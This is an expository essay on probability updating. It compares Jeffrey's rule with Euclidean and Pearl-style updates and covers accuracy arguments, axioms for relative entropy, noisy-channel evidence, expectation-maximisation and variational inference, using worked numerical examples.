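The probability of a sale is now 0.465, instead of the 0.42 given by Jeffrey's rule. The shopkeeper has also become certain that the cloth will sell if it is violet, although the candlelight showed nothing about customers. This is the smaller change by the Euclidean measure, with a squared distance of 0.161 against 0.168 for Jeffrey's rule.

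The Euclidean answer also depends on how finely the shopkeeper divides the possibilities. Suppose each sale is equally likely to happen in the morning or the afternoon, and the shopkeeper lists morning and afternoon sales separately. Green then has three possibilities, two of them sales, and each gains a third of the 0.40. After the same adjustment for the other colours, the probability of a sale is 0.523, although the shopkeeper has learned nothing more. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.42 with either list.

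### The argument from accuracy

This rule has a serious argument behind it. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the idea that a person's degrees of belief should be as close to the truth as possible. They measure inaccuracy by a quadratic score, usually known as the Brier score after Glenn Brier, who used it to assess weather forecasts. If v is the possibility that is actually true, the ideal distribution gives v probability 1 and everything else 0. The inaccuracy of Q is its squared Euclidean distance from this ideal:

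B(Q, v) = (1 − Q(v))² + the sum of Q(w)² over all other w.

Nobody knows which possibility is true, so Leitgeb and Pettigrew tell the person to minimise expected inaccuracy, using the prior P to work out the expectation. The candidates are the distributions with the new marginals. Since B(Q, v) equals 1 − 2Q(v) plus the sum of all the Q(w)², its expectation is

1 − 2 × (sum of P(w)Q(w)) + sum of Q(w)² = sum of (Q(w) − P(w))² + 1 − sum of P(w)².

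The last two terms on the right don't involve Q, so the candidate with the highest expected accuracy under the prior is the one nearest to the prior in squared Euclidean distance.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew illustrate the result with a person seen from far away, who may be Paul, Jeff or Taj, with prior probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Paul and Jeff are male and Taj is female. A further look changes the probability that the person is male from 5/6 to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, while the Euclidean rule subtracts the same amount from each man's probability and gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The expected inaccuracy is 39/50, or 0.780, for Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew print 35/54, about 0.648, for their own rule, but this is an arithmetical slip, and the correct value is 7/9, about 0.778. Their rule still has the lower expected inaccuracy, as the theorem guarantees, but only by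 about 0.002.

Unlike Jeffrey's rule, the Euclidean rule does not include ordinary conditioning as a special case. If the shopkeeper adopts the constraint that green has probability 1, each green possibility gains 0.35 and the chance of a sale becomes 0.47, whereas conditioning on green gives 0.4. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept this difference because they think learning a proposition for certain is different from having experience only change some probabilities. In the first case, you rule out the possibilities in which the proposition is false, and minimising expected Brier inaccuracy over the remaining ones gives conditioning. In the second, every possibility remains open and stays in the expectation, even one that ends up with probability zero.

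They consider it a virtue that their rule can raise a probability from zero, which Jeffrey's rule can't do. But they don't claim to have refuted Jeffrey's rule. If a person's evidence requires rigidity as well as the new marginals, only one candidate is left, so minimising inaccuracy trivially gives Jeffrey's rule. In their view, one cannot tell from accuracy whether to impose rigidity, and sometimes one shouldn't. Their result strengthens Wagner's complaint about the minimisation, because with the Brier score a person who wants rigidity has to add it as a constraint.

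### Levinstein's reply

In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Ben Levinstein (2012) takes the rule as a reason to reject the score. He describes a car behind an opaque door. You are about 95 per cent sure that the car is blue, and otherwise it is red. You also think the probability that ghosts exist is about 0.0005, whatever the colour of the car. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99 per cent sure that the car is red.

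The Euclidean rule now has to raise the probability of "red" from about 0.05 to 0.99. It splits the increase equally between "red and ghosts" and "red and no ghosts", so each gains about 0.47. Seeing a red car therefore leaves you about 47 per cent confident that there are ghosts. If you had become certain that the car was red and conditioned on that, your probability for ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005, as it does under Jeffrey's rule.

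In another of his cases, you think the president has a 43 per cent chance of re-election, but only 25 per cent if unemployment rises. You then become 98 per cent sure that unemployment will rise. Jeffrey's rule lowers the chance of re-election to about 25 per cent. The Euclidean rule raises it to 44 per cent, even though you thought rising unemployment would hurt the president's chances.

Defenders of the Brier score could block these results by adding rigidity as a constraint. Levinstein objects that this is ad hoc without a further reason, and that it conflicts with the purpose of the theory, because if accuracy is what matters, a person shouldn't give up expected accuracy to preserve some conditional probabilities. This seems right against someone who holds that accuracy is the only source of norms for belief. It has less force against Leitgeb and Pettigrew's position, which allows the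 evidence to place any constraint on the new beliefs, including on conditional probabilities. In the ghost case, you have a reason to keep the probability of ghosts given a red car unchanged, since all you saw was a colour. But if you can make that judgment, it gives you Jeffrey's rule without appealing to accuracy.

Levinstein prefers the logarithmic score, which measures the inaccuracy of Q as −log Q(v), where v is again the true possibility. The expected inaccuracy, using the prior, is

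−sum of P(w) log Q(w) = sum of P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)) − sum of P(w) log P(w).

The first sum on the right is KL(P‖Q). The other doesn't involve Q, so minimising expected logarithmic inaccuracy is the same as minimising relative entropy in the candidate-second order, and the result is Jeffrey's rule. The logarithmic score also explains why unsold violet cloth keeps some probability. The prior gives that outcome a probability of 0.08, and a person who gave it none would have infinite inaccuracy if the cloth turned out to be violet and went unsold.

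Levinstein's proof uses calculus on two possibilities at a time. If they have prior probabilities p1 and p2 and must share a total q, the best split into q1 and q2 makes p1/q1 equal to p2/q2. Both probabilities therefore change by the same factor, and applying this to every pair in a cell gives Jeffrey's rule.

Levinstein rejects the Brier score because it leads to the Euclidean rule, which has bad consequences, and recommends the logarithmic score partly because it leads to a better rule. That is a reasonable way to choose between scores, but someone who chooses the logarithmic score for that reason can't then use it as independent support for Jeffrey's rule.

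Using the prior to judge the candidates is also odd. After looking at the cloth, the shopkeeper no longer gives violet a probability of 0.40, yet the expectation still gives it that weight. Levinstein raises this problem himself and replies with a thought experiment. Alice uses the Brier score but updates by Jeffrey's rule. Before the door opens, she compares two other people. Leopold has the opinions that the Euclidean rule would give her after the door opened, and Jeff has those that Jeffrey's rule would give her. By the Brier score, she expects Leopold to be more accurate. If an evil scientist forced her to take a pill that gave her one of their sets of opinions, she would choose Leopold's. But if a sensory experience made her 99 per cent sure that the car was red, she would adopt Jeff's.

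The example shows that combining the Brier score with Jeffrey's rule is uncomfortable, but it is less clear that the combination is irrational. The pill gives Alice no evidence, so when she chooses it, her prior is still her best guide to the truth. The experience may give her evidence that her prior was wrong, in which case she has less reason to follow its ranking of Leopold and Jeff.

### Axioms for relative entropy

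Jeffrey's rule can't single out relative entropy, so its supporters need some other requirement that does. John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed a set in 1980, in *Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy*. They placed four axioms on the method of updating:

- **Uniqueness.** The same prior and the same information always lead to a single result.
- **Invariance.** The result doesn't depend on the coordinates you use to describe the possibilities.
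- **System independence.** If the prior treats two systems as independent and you receive separate information about each, it makes no difference whether you update them separately or together.
- **Subset independence.** If you divide the possibilities into cells and receive separate information about each cell, it makes no difference whether you update the probabilities within a cell on their own or as part of the whole. This holds even if you also learn new total probabilities for the cells.

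The axioms are too weak when there are finitely many possibilities. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation..."*, repaired the proof by adding an axiom requiring that you keep your prior if it already agrees with the new information.

Subset independence and this additional axiom are enough to derive Jeffrey's rule. Suppose you learn new marginals for the cells and nothing about what happens inside them. Subset independence lets you update the probabilities within each cell separately. You have no new information about those probabilities, so by the additional axiom they stay the same, which is what rigidity requires. This argument doesn't use a measure of closeness. Someone who doubts that rigidity is a good default will have the same doubt about subset independence.

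System independence singles out relative entropy among the f-divergences. Suppose two coins start out fair and independent, and new evidence gives heads a probability of 0.8 on one and 0.7 on the other. Minimising KL(Q‖P) keeps the coins independent, so two heads have probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Minimising chi-squared divergence instead gives 0.50, which makes the coins dependent although nothing in the evidence connected them.

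When the information consists of separate constraints on two systems, the minimum of an f-divergence occurs where the slope f′(Q(w)/P(w)) is a sum of two terms, one for each system. If the systems are independent under both P and Q, the ratio Q(w)/P(w) is a product of two factors, one for each system. The slope f′ must therefore turn products into sums. Among smooth functions, only a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant does this, so f(t) is a multiple of t log t plus a linear part that has no effect on the choice. This gives the candidate-first order of relative entropy. The candidate-second order doesn't meet the requirement, because its f(t) is −log t, which has slope −1/t. The axioms therefore support the candidate-first order, while the argument from logarithmic accuracy supports the candidate-second order.

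Jos Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that Shore and Johnson assume more than consistency requires. If you know that two systems are independent, it is hard to deny that you should get the same answer by treating them separately or together. But separate information about two coins doesn't show that they are independent, and Shore and Johnson's proof requires the new distribution to treat them as independent anyway. A person could reasonably say that the evidence leaves open whether they are.

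The weaker requirement, which applies only when you know that the systems are independent, permits a family of measures named after Alfréd Rényi:

R(Q, P) = log(sum of Q(w)^α P(w)^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

where α is any positive number other than 1. As α approaches 1, the measure approaches KL(Q‖P). If Q and P both make two systems independent, the sum inside the logarithm is a product of one sum for each system, so the divergences of the two systems add. You can then minimise them separately or together with the same result. Korbel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, likewise find that Shore and Johnson's axioms allow a one-parameter class of entropies.

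This dispute does not affect Jeffrey's rule. For each α, minimising the Rényi measure is equivalent to minimising an f-divergence where f(t) is a power of t, with a minus sign if α is below 1. These functions are all strictly convex, so every member of the family gives Jeffrey's rule on a partition.

Another argument for relative entropy requires that amounts of information about independent systems add up. Williams had doubts about additivity. One reason for doubt is that minimising a measure uses only its ranking of the candidates, while additivity can depend on its scale. For example, chi-squared divergence isn't additive, but adding 1 to it gives a quantity that multiplies over independent systems, and the logarithm of that quantity, which is the Rényi measure with α = 2, is additive. Both measures rank the candidates the same way, so additivity alone can't show that the choices made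 by minimising chi-squared divergence are wrong.

Csiszár (1991), in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, starts from postulates for any rule that selects one object from those that satisfy some constraints. His basic postulates imply that the rule minimises some function, which measures distance from the prior guess if there is one. One further postulate narrows the choice to f-divergences, and another narrows it to Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence measures how far the value of a convex function of distributions at Q lies above the function's tangent at P. The sum of Q(w)² gives squared Euclidean distance, and the sum of Q(w) log Q(w) gives KL(Q‖P).

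Among measures that are sums over possibilities, KL(Q‖P) is, up to a constant multiple, the only one that is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence. Because it is an f-divergence, minimising it preserves proportions within cells. Because it is a Bregman divergence, it satisfies the version of Pythagoras' theorem that held for the cloth. Squared Euclidean distance has only the second of these properties, and Hellinger distance has only the first. Csiszár's approach also yields axioms for the method of least squares, which minimises squared Euclidean distance. So choosing the nearest object leads specifically to relative entropy only if one adds the postulates that distinguish it.

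In *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011), the economist Alexis Akira Toda builds the measure from the change in a single proposition's probability. Toda requires the information gained when a probability moves from p to q to be a smooth function of p and q that increases with q. The gain must be zero if the probability doesn't change, and the total gain must be the same whatever intermediate values the probability passes through. These conditions make the gain G(q) − G(p) for some function G. Toda then requires the gain to stay the same if p and q are multiplied by the same number, which makes it a multiple of log(q/p). Averaging this gain, weighted by the new probabilities, gives KL(Q‖P).

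The multiplication requirement is what introduces ratios, since the plain difference q − p satisfies all the other conditions. Toda defends this requirement by arguing that the measure should not depend on the choice of unit. That would be persuasive for lengths, which can be measured in metres or feet, but the unit for probabilities is already fixed because the probabilities of all the possibilities must sum to 1.

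The main axiom in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, a 2022 paper in economic theory, is that if two pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other, the order in which they arrive should make no difference. This axiom and two others define a class of updating rules. A fourth, Conservatism, requires people to adjust their beliefs just enough to accept the new information, and it leaves only the rule of minimising relative entropy. These axioms concern how beliefs respond to evidence, so someone can assess them without first deciding how to measure the distance between two distributions.

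## What does the rule do when evidence reaches a belief through a noisy observation?

In the cloth example, the shopkeeper assigned new probabilities to the colours, and every possibility had one definite colour. But often what you observe depends only partly on what you care about. For example, most people with a disease test positive for it, but some test negative, and a few healthy people test positive. Jeffrey's rule can handle such cases too, but your new beliefs may then fail to predict the frequencies you updated on.

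Information theorists describe a noisy observation by a channel, a table C(y|x) that gives the probability of each observation y for each hidden state x. Together with a prior P(x) over the states, the channel yields a prediction, which is the probability you expect each observation to have:

P(y) = sum over x of P(x) C(y|x).

Bayes' theorem runs the channel backwards and gives the probability of each state after a definite observation:

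P(x|y) = P(x) C(y|x) / P(y).

The new information is a distribution t(y) over the observations, such as the share of tests that came back positive. In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, Jeffrey's rule becomes an average of these posteriors, weighted by t:

J(x) = sum over y of t(y) P(x|y).

Any observation with a positive weight must have had a positive predicted probability. A partition is the special case in which each state can produce only one observation, so every entry in the channel is 0 or 1. The states that produce observation y form a cell, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

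### One test, three answers

Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, consider a disease with a prevalence of 5%. A test for it comes back positive with probability 0.9 for a sick person (90% sensitivity) and 0.05 for a healthy person (95% specificity). Jacobs and Stein ask how probable the disease is if three tests give two positives and one negative.

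The prior predicts a positive result with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925. The probability of disease is 0.045/0.0925 = 0.486 after a positive result and 0.005/0.9075 = 0.0055 after a negative one. Two thirds of the results were positive, so Jeffrey's rule gives

2/3 × 0.486 + 1/3 × 0.0055 = 0.326.

The main alternative is Pearl's rule, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It multiplies the prior by a likelihood that represents the strength of the evidence, then rescales the result to sum to 1. If you apply it once for each test, the weight for disease is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00405 and the weight for health is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.00226, so the probability of disease is 0.642.

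You could also apply Pearl's rule once, using the mixed evidence as a single likelihood of 2/3 for "positive" and 1/3 for "negative". The likelihood of the evidence is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633 for a sick person and 0.35 for a healthy one, so the probability of disease is only 0.087.

All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions.

| Update | Probability of disease | A situation it fits |
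|---|---|---|
| Pearl's rule, once per test | 0.642 | One person took all three tests |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.326 | Three people took one test each, and you pick one of them at random |
| Pearl's rule, once | 0.087 | One person took one test, and a blurred printout supports "positive" over "negative" by two to one |

The figure of 0.642 assumes that the test's errors are independent, so a sick person who gets one false negative is no more likely to get another. Under that assumption, the figure comes from ordinary conditioning on three results.

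Jeffrey's rule also applies to one person with one blurred printout, if you end up with a probability of 2/3 that the result is positive. In the last row of the table, by contrast, the ratio of two to one describes only the printout. Positive results were rare to begin with, so that printout raises the probability of a positive result only from 0.0925 to 0.17. To raise it to 2/3, a printout would have to favour "positive" by about 20 to 1.

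You can therefore translate between the rules. Jeffrey's rule with weights t(y) gives the same answer as Pearl's rule with likelihoods t(y)/P(y). *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* explains this translation and credits it to the computer scientists Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche. Which rule to use depends on whether a number like 70% is your final opinion or only the strength of the new evidence.

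The choice can make a large difference. In another example from the same paper, a burglary has a prior probability of 1% and almost always sets off an alarm, which otherwise hardly ever sounds. You are "70% sure" that you heard the alarm. If 70% is your final probability that it sounded, the probability of a burglary is 69%. If you mean that what you heard favoured "alarm" over "no alarm" by 70 to 30, the probability of a burglary is 2%.

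### Individuals and populations

Jacobs and Stein suggest that repeated use of Pearl's rule is about an individual, while Jeffrey's rule is about a population. They illustrate Jeffrey's rule with a nightclub whose managers want three quarters of the people inside to be rock fans and the rest pop fans. The doorman has a device that displays "rock" or "pop" in those proportions, and he admits the next person in the queue only if their taste matches the display.

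If he changes the display only after admitting someone, about 75% of those inside will be rock fans, however few are in the queue, which is Jeffrey's rule. The rule also describes how the club's mix of ages will change, since the rock fans he admits are a random sample of those in the queue. If he changes the display after every person, admitted or not, the proportion of rock fans inside depends on the proportion in the queue. If 20% of the queue are rock fans, only 43% of those inside will be. This is a single use of Pearl's rule, because it multiplies the queue's proportions by the display's.

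Larger samples make the difference between individuals and populations clearer. Jacobs and Stein imagine 3,000 tests with 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. If all the tests are of one person, applying Pearl's rule repeatedly makes the disease practically certain, because a healthy person would almost never get so many positives. Jeffrey's rule still gives 0.326, because it depends only on the proportions of positives and negatives.

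This result is strange for a population. If 3,000 people from a group with 5% prevalence took the test, you would expect about 280 positives. If 2,000 tested positive, you should doubt that the group's prevalence is 5%, but Jeffrey's rule still uses that figure to interpret every result. Its answer is right for a population only if you are sure of the prevalence and attribute the extra positives to chance, which is reasonable with three tests but not with 3,000.

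Specialists don't agree on how to treat such data. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) describes sending a similar question to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics, without saying whether the three tests were on the same person. Seventeen replied, and none used Jeffrey's rule. Most of those in AI used Pearl's rule throughout. Most of those in medical statistics calculated the probability of the results as if each test were on a new person, but three of them then switched to Pearl's rule for the update.

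In that survey the test had a specificity of only 60%. Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of disease from 0.05 to 0.073, while repeated use of Pearl's rule lowers it to 0.043. Jacobs finds an increase more sensible, because two positives out of three is more than the 42.5% expected from the prior. That is a good argument if the tests were on different people. But if they were all on one person, the negative result matters more, because sick people rarely get one. The probability of two positives and a negative, in a given order, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for a sick person and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for a healthy one, so the results are slight evidence of health.

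### Jacobs's theorem

After an update by Jeffrey's rule, passing the new distribution J through the channel gives a new prediction. On a partition, this prediction matches t exactly. In the medical example, the new probability of a positive result is 0.326 × 0.9 + 0.674 × 0.05 = 0.327. This is closer to the observed 0.667 than the old prediction of 0.0925, but still far below it.

Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proved that Jeffrey's rule never increases KL(t‖prediction), the divergence between the data distribution t and the prediction, for any channel, prior and t. In the medical example, the divergence falls from 0.98 to 0.24.

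You can also state the theorem in terms of likelihood. Jacobs and Stein show that, if each observation comes from a freshly drawn state, a distribution over the states has a lower divergence from the data exactly when it makes the data more probable. The probability that three randomly drawn people produce two positives and a negative rises from 0.023 under the prior to 0.216 under J.

Jacobs's original proof reduces the claim to an inequality about averages, then proves it with results on matrix eigenvalues. He called one of these results a "mathematical bazooka" and asked whether there was an easier way. By 2024, he had an elementary proof for data that consist of counts, based on a lemma from a 1970 paper by Leonard Baum and colleagues. Pinzón and Palamidessi give another short proof, which also shows where the improvement comes from.

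Let Q be any candidate distribution over the states, with prediction Q(y) and posteriors Q(x|y) calculated from the same channel. Define its average log-likelihood as

L(Q) = sum over y of t(y) log Q(y).

The divergence KL(t‖prediction) equals the sum of t(y) log t(y) minus L(Q). The sum doesn't depend on Q, so reducing the divergence is the same as raising L.

By Bayes' theorem, Q(y) = Q(x) C(y|x) / Q(x|y) for any state x that can produce y. The same holds for P. When you divide one equation by the other, the channel cancels:

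log(Q(y)/P(y)) = log(Q(x)/P(x)) + log(P(x|y)/Q(x|y)).

Now average both sides over all pairs of x and y, with weights t(y)P(x|y). The left-hand side becomes L(Q) − L(P). In the first term on the right, the weights for each state x add up to J(x), so the average is the sum of J(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)), which equals KL(J‖P) − KL(J‖Q). The result is

L(Q) − L(P) = KL(J‖P) − KL(J‖Q) + sum over y of t(y) KL(P(·|y)‖Q(·|y)).

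The last sum can't be negative. If Q = J, the term KL(J‖Q) disappears and the remaining terms on the right are at least zero, which proves the theorem. The identity also shows that the divergence falls by at least KL(J‖P), so it always falls unless the rule leaves the prior unchanged. In the medical example, KL(J‖P) is 0.380 and the last sum is 0.362, which add up to the fall of 0.742.

Statisticians know this argument from expectation-maximisation (EM), an iterative method for fitting models with hidden states. In each round, the expectation step uses the current distribution to calculate P(x|y), the probability of each hidden state given each observation. The maximisation step then chooses the distribution that best fits the data completed with these probabilities. Here that means minimising KL(J‖Q), which gives J, so with a fixed channel one round of EM is one application of Jeffrey's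 rule.

Jacobs (2023), in *A principled approach to Expectation Maximisation and Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, treats Jeffrey's rule as the expectation step of EM and uses the maximisation step to improve the channel as well. He tests the method on 1,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of three binomial distributions with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. After four rounds, the divergence has fallen from 0.853 to 0.011, and the estimated weights are 0.535, 0.309 and 0.156.

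The title of Pinzón and Palamidessi's paper calls Jeffrey's rule a "minimizer" of relative entropy, but they prove only that the rule never increases this divergence. In the medical example, J leaves a divergence of 0.24, while a probability of disease of 0.725 would bring it to zero, because 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.05 is about 2/3.

### The exact minimum on pairs

Jeffrey's rule does give an exact minimum if you consider the state and the observation together. The possibilities are then pairs, such as "sick and positive", with prior probabilities P(x)C(y|x). The observations form a partition of these pairs, and t gives the new marginals. By the earlier theorem, the closest joint distribution to the prior that has these marginals is

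R(x, y) = t(y) P(x|y).

Adding up R(x, y) over the observations gives J(x), the same distribution over states as before.

| Possibility | Prior | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive | 0.0450 | 0.3243 |
| Sick, negative | 0.0050 | 0.0018 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.0475 | 0.3423 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.9025 | 0.3315 |

The two positive rows now add up to 2/3, which matches the data. The posteriors P(x|y) are the same as before, so rigidity holds. But in the new joint distribution, 99% of sick people and 51% of healthy people test positive, compared with 90% and 5% in the original channel. The prediction of 0.327 falls short of 2/3 because it is computed from J and the old channel instead of these new rates.

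The relative entropy of R to the prior is 0.983, the same as the divergence between the data and the original prediction. Of this, 0.380 comes from the change in the probability of disease and 0.603 from the change in the test's error rates. The smallest change to the joint distribution is therefore mostly a change in your beliefs about the test's errors.

Whether this makes sense depends on what t represents. Suppose t is your opinion about a single blurred printout. The printout is evidence that this result was positive, even if the patient is healthy, so the probability of "positive" given "healthy" should rise for this test. The laboratory's usual error rates still apply to the next test, so you can consistently give probability 0.667 to a positive result on the test already done and 0.327 to a positive result if the same patient takes another.

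Suppose instead that t is the frequency of positives in a large group, and you have good evidence that the usual error rates apply to this group, so you can't accept that 51% of its healthy members tested positive. The posteriors P(x|y) then have to change, because a positive result is a stronger sign of disease in a group where the disease is common. At a prevalence of 72.5%, the probability of disease given a positive result is 0.98, not 0.49. Rigidity is therefore false, and Jeffrey's rule gives the wrong prevalence for the group.

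### Repeating the update

Because J doesn't fully account for the data, you could treat it as a new prior and apply the rule again with the same t and channel. In the medical example, this has the following effect.

| Number of updates | Probability of disease | Predicted share of positives | Divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.614 | 0.572 | 0.019 |
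| 3 | 0.692 | 0.638 | 0.002 |
| Limit | 0.725 | 0.667 | 0 |

The limit is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the prevalence that makes the observed frequencies most probable. The original 5% does not affect it, because any starting point strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same limit.

This is useful in Pinzón and Palamidessi's set-up, where the hidden states are independent draws from an unknown distribution and the aim is to estimate that distribution from the observations. The starting distribution is only a first guess, so erasing it through repeated updates does no harm.

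Someone who revises a belief by repeating an update counts the same evidence many times. Jacobs's 2023 paper treats the cloth example as a channel, with "sold" and "unsold" as the hidden states and the colour as the observation. One update lowers the probability of a sale from 0.56 to 0.42, as before, and the divergence from 0.444 to 0.368. But if the shopkeeper repeats the update, the probability of a sale falls to 0.30, then 0.20, and approaches zero. Violet is the only colour that is more common among cloth that sells, and after looking by candlelight the shopkeeper gives it a probability of only 0.05. The best fit to the colour probabilities is therefore that no cloth sells, a conclusion that a single look can't justify.

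If the shopkeeper uses the original partition, with six combinations of colour and sale, repeating the update changes nothing. The colours already have their new probabilities after the first update, so every factor in the second is 1 and the probability of a sale stays at 0.42. The two versions agree on the first update but differ on the second because the partition version keeps the whole revised joint distribution, while the channel version keeps only the probability of a sale.

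Repeating an update is different from having more data with the same proportions. A single update by Jeffrey's rule gives the same result for 3,000 tests as for three if the proportions are the same. Pearl's rule updates again for each further test, and each separate result is counted exactly once, as it should be.

The result of updating by Jeffrey's rule also generally depends on the order of the updates, unlike with Pearl's rule, where updates always commute because multiplication does. In Jacobs's 2024 example, one batch of tests has two positives and a negative, and another has one positive and two negatives. The probability of disease ends up at 0.059 if the batch with more positives comes first and 0.061 if it comes last. Order matters even more on a single partition, because the latest marginals replace the earlier ones. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* suggests that this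 sensitivity may be an advantage in a model of human thinking, since people also respond to the order in which they hear things. That might help to describe how people think, but it gives no reason to think that they should weigh evidence by its order.

### Where the guarantee fails

Pearl's rule doesn't always bring the prediction closer to the data. A counterexample in Jacobs's 2021 paper has two equally probable states, 0 and 1, and three possible observations, a, b and c. The channel and the data are as follows.

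| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in state 0 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Probability in state 1 | 7/25 | 7/25 | 11/25 |
| Data t | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The divergence between the data and the prior's prediction is 0.238. Jeffrey's rule lowers the probability of state 0 to 0.433 and the divergence to 0.221. Pearl's rule, which treats the same three numbers as likelihoods, raises the probability of state 0 to 0.507 and the divergence to 0.240.

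Pearl's rule instead guarantees that the update never lowers the average likelihood of the evidence. If the likelihood has an average of m and a variance of v under the prior, its average after the update is m + v/m, which can't be less than m. In the counterexample, Pearl's rule raises this average from 0.31074 to 0.31079, while Jeffrey's rule lowers it to 0.31019. The differences are tiny, but they show that neither rule has the other's guarantee.

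Jacobs's theorem also depends on how you measure the fit between prediction and data. He gives another example, with the same prior and data, in which the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 in state 0 and 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56 in state 1. The prior predicts a with probability 0.105, far below the observed 0.5, and overestimates both b and c, so the variation distance equals the shortfall for a, 0.395. Observation b favours state 0 strongly enough to outweigh a and c, so Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of state 0 to 0.508. But a is slightly less common in that state, so the shortfall grows, though by less than 0.0001. Pearl's rule also increases the shortfall.

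The earlier result about f-divergences still applies to the joint distribution of states and observations, because the observations form a partition. But the guarantee of a better prediction through the old channel is narrower, because its proof uses the logarithm to separate the change in the states from the change in the posteriors. Jacobs leaves open which other measures, if any, would give the same guarantee.

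## How does Jeffrey's rule fit into standard variational inference?

Variational inference and the usual derivation of Jeffrey's rule both choose a distribution by minimising a relative entropy. But statisticians developed variational inference for a different purpose, to approximate Bayesian posteriors that would take too long to compute. You can rewrite Jeffrey's problem as a variational inference problem, but only once you know the new marginals.

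### Approximating a posterior

Let L(x) be the likelihood of some evidence, meaning its probability if the hidden state is x. The Bayesian posterior is

q*(x) = P(x) L(x) / Z, where Z = sum over x of P(x) L(x).

The product P(x)L(x) is usually easy to compute for any one state, but Z is difficult because computing it requires the product for every state. If a doctor considers 30 diseases, each of which the patient may or may not have, there are 2^30 states, or more than a billion.

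Variational inference replaces this sum with a search through a family of simpler distributions. The doctor might consider only distributions that treat the diseases as independent, which take 30 numbers to describe. The aim is to find the member q of the family with the smallest KL(q‖q*). This seems to require q*, the very thing the doctor can't compute, but substituting the formula for q* gives

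KL(q‖q*) = E_q[−log L] + KL(q‖P) + log Z,

where E_q is the average under q. Since log Z is the same for every q, it is enough to minimise the other two terms. Their sum is the free energy F(q), a name borrowed from statistical physics.

The term E_q[−log L] is high if q puts most of its probability on states that make the evidence improbable, and KL(q‖P) is high if q is far from the prior. In the medical test example, the prevalence of the disease is 5%, and a positive result has a likelihood of 0.9 if the patient is sick and 0.05 if not. The table gives the free energy of three possible responses to one positive result.

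| Probability of disease | E_q[−log L] | KL(q‖P) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no change) | 2.851 | 0 | 2.851 |
| 0.486 (Bayesian posterior) | 1.590 | 0.791 | 2.381 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.105 | 2.996 | 3.101 |

The Bayesian posterior does best, and this is true in general. Rearranging the equation above gives

F(q) = KL(q‖q*) − log Z.

Relative entropy is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so if every distribution is a candidate, q* is the unique minimizer. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, give this proof and trace the result to 1975 work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan. Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in 1988. *A Generalization of Amari's Bayesian Duality* (2026) traces it further back, to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs in 1902.

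### Comparing the two problems

Jeffrey's problem and variational inference both use the candidate distribution as the first argument of the relative entropy. They differ in how they incorporate evidence and in which candidates they allow.

| | Jeffrey's problem | Bayes' rule as optimisation | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | New marginals | A likelihood | A likelihood |
| Quantity minimised | KL(Q‖P) | Free energy | Free energy |
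| Candidates | All distributions with the new marginals | All distributions | A simpler family |
| Answer | Jeffrey's rule, exactly | The posterior, exactly | Usually an approximation |

In Jeffrey's problem, the evidence excludes every candidate with the wrong marginals and has no further effect. In the free energy, the evidence penalizes some candidates more than others, and it excludes candidates only if the likelihood is zero somewhere. Neither problem involves approximation unless we restrict the family of candidates.

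Ordinary conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's problem in which one new marginal probability equals 1. The essay *Bayes' rule from minimum relative entropy* points out that variational inference solves this case with the added condition that the distribution over hidden states must belong to the chosen family.

### Turning the new marginals into a likelihood

To express Jeffrey's rule in terms of free energy, use the likelihoods that translate it into Pearl's rule. For every possibility w in cell Ei,

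L(w) = ai/P(Ei).

For the cloth, this is 7/3 for green, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet. A real likelihood can't exceed 1, but only the ratios matter, so you could divide all three values by 7/3 without changing the resulting probabilities. Without that division, the products P(w)L(w) are the probabilities given by Jeffrey's rule. They sum to 1, so Z = 1 and the minimum free energy is zero.

The free energy also ranks the original candidates as before. Any candidate with the new colour probabilities has an average −log L of −0.444, whatever it implies about sales. Its free energy is therefore KL(Q‖P) − 0.444, and subtracting the same constant from every candidate doesn't change their order. Candidates with other colour probabilities are also allowed now, but they all have a higher free energy than the result of Jeffrey's rule. The prior, for example, has a free energy of 0.632.

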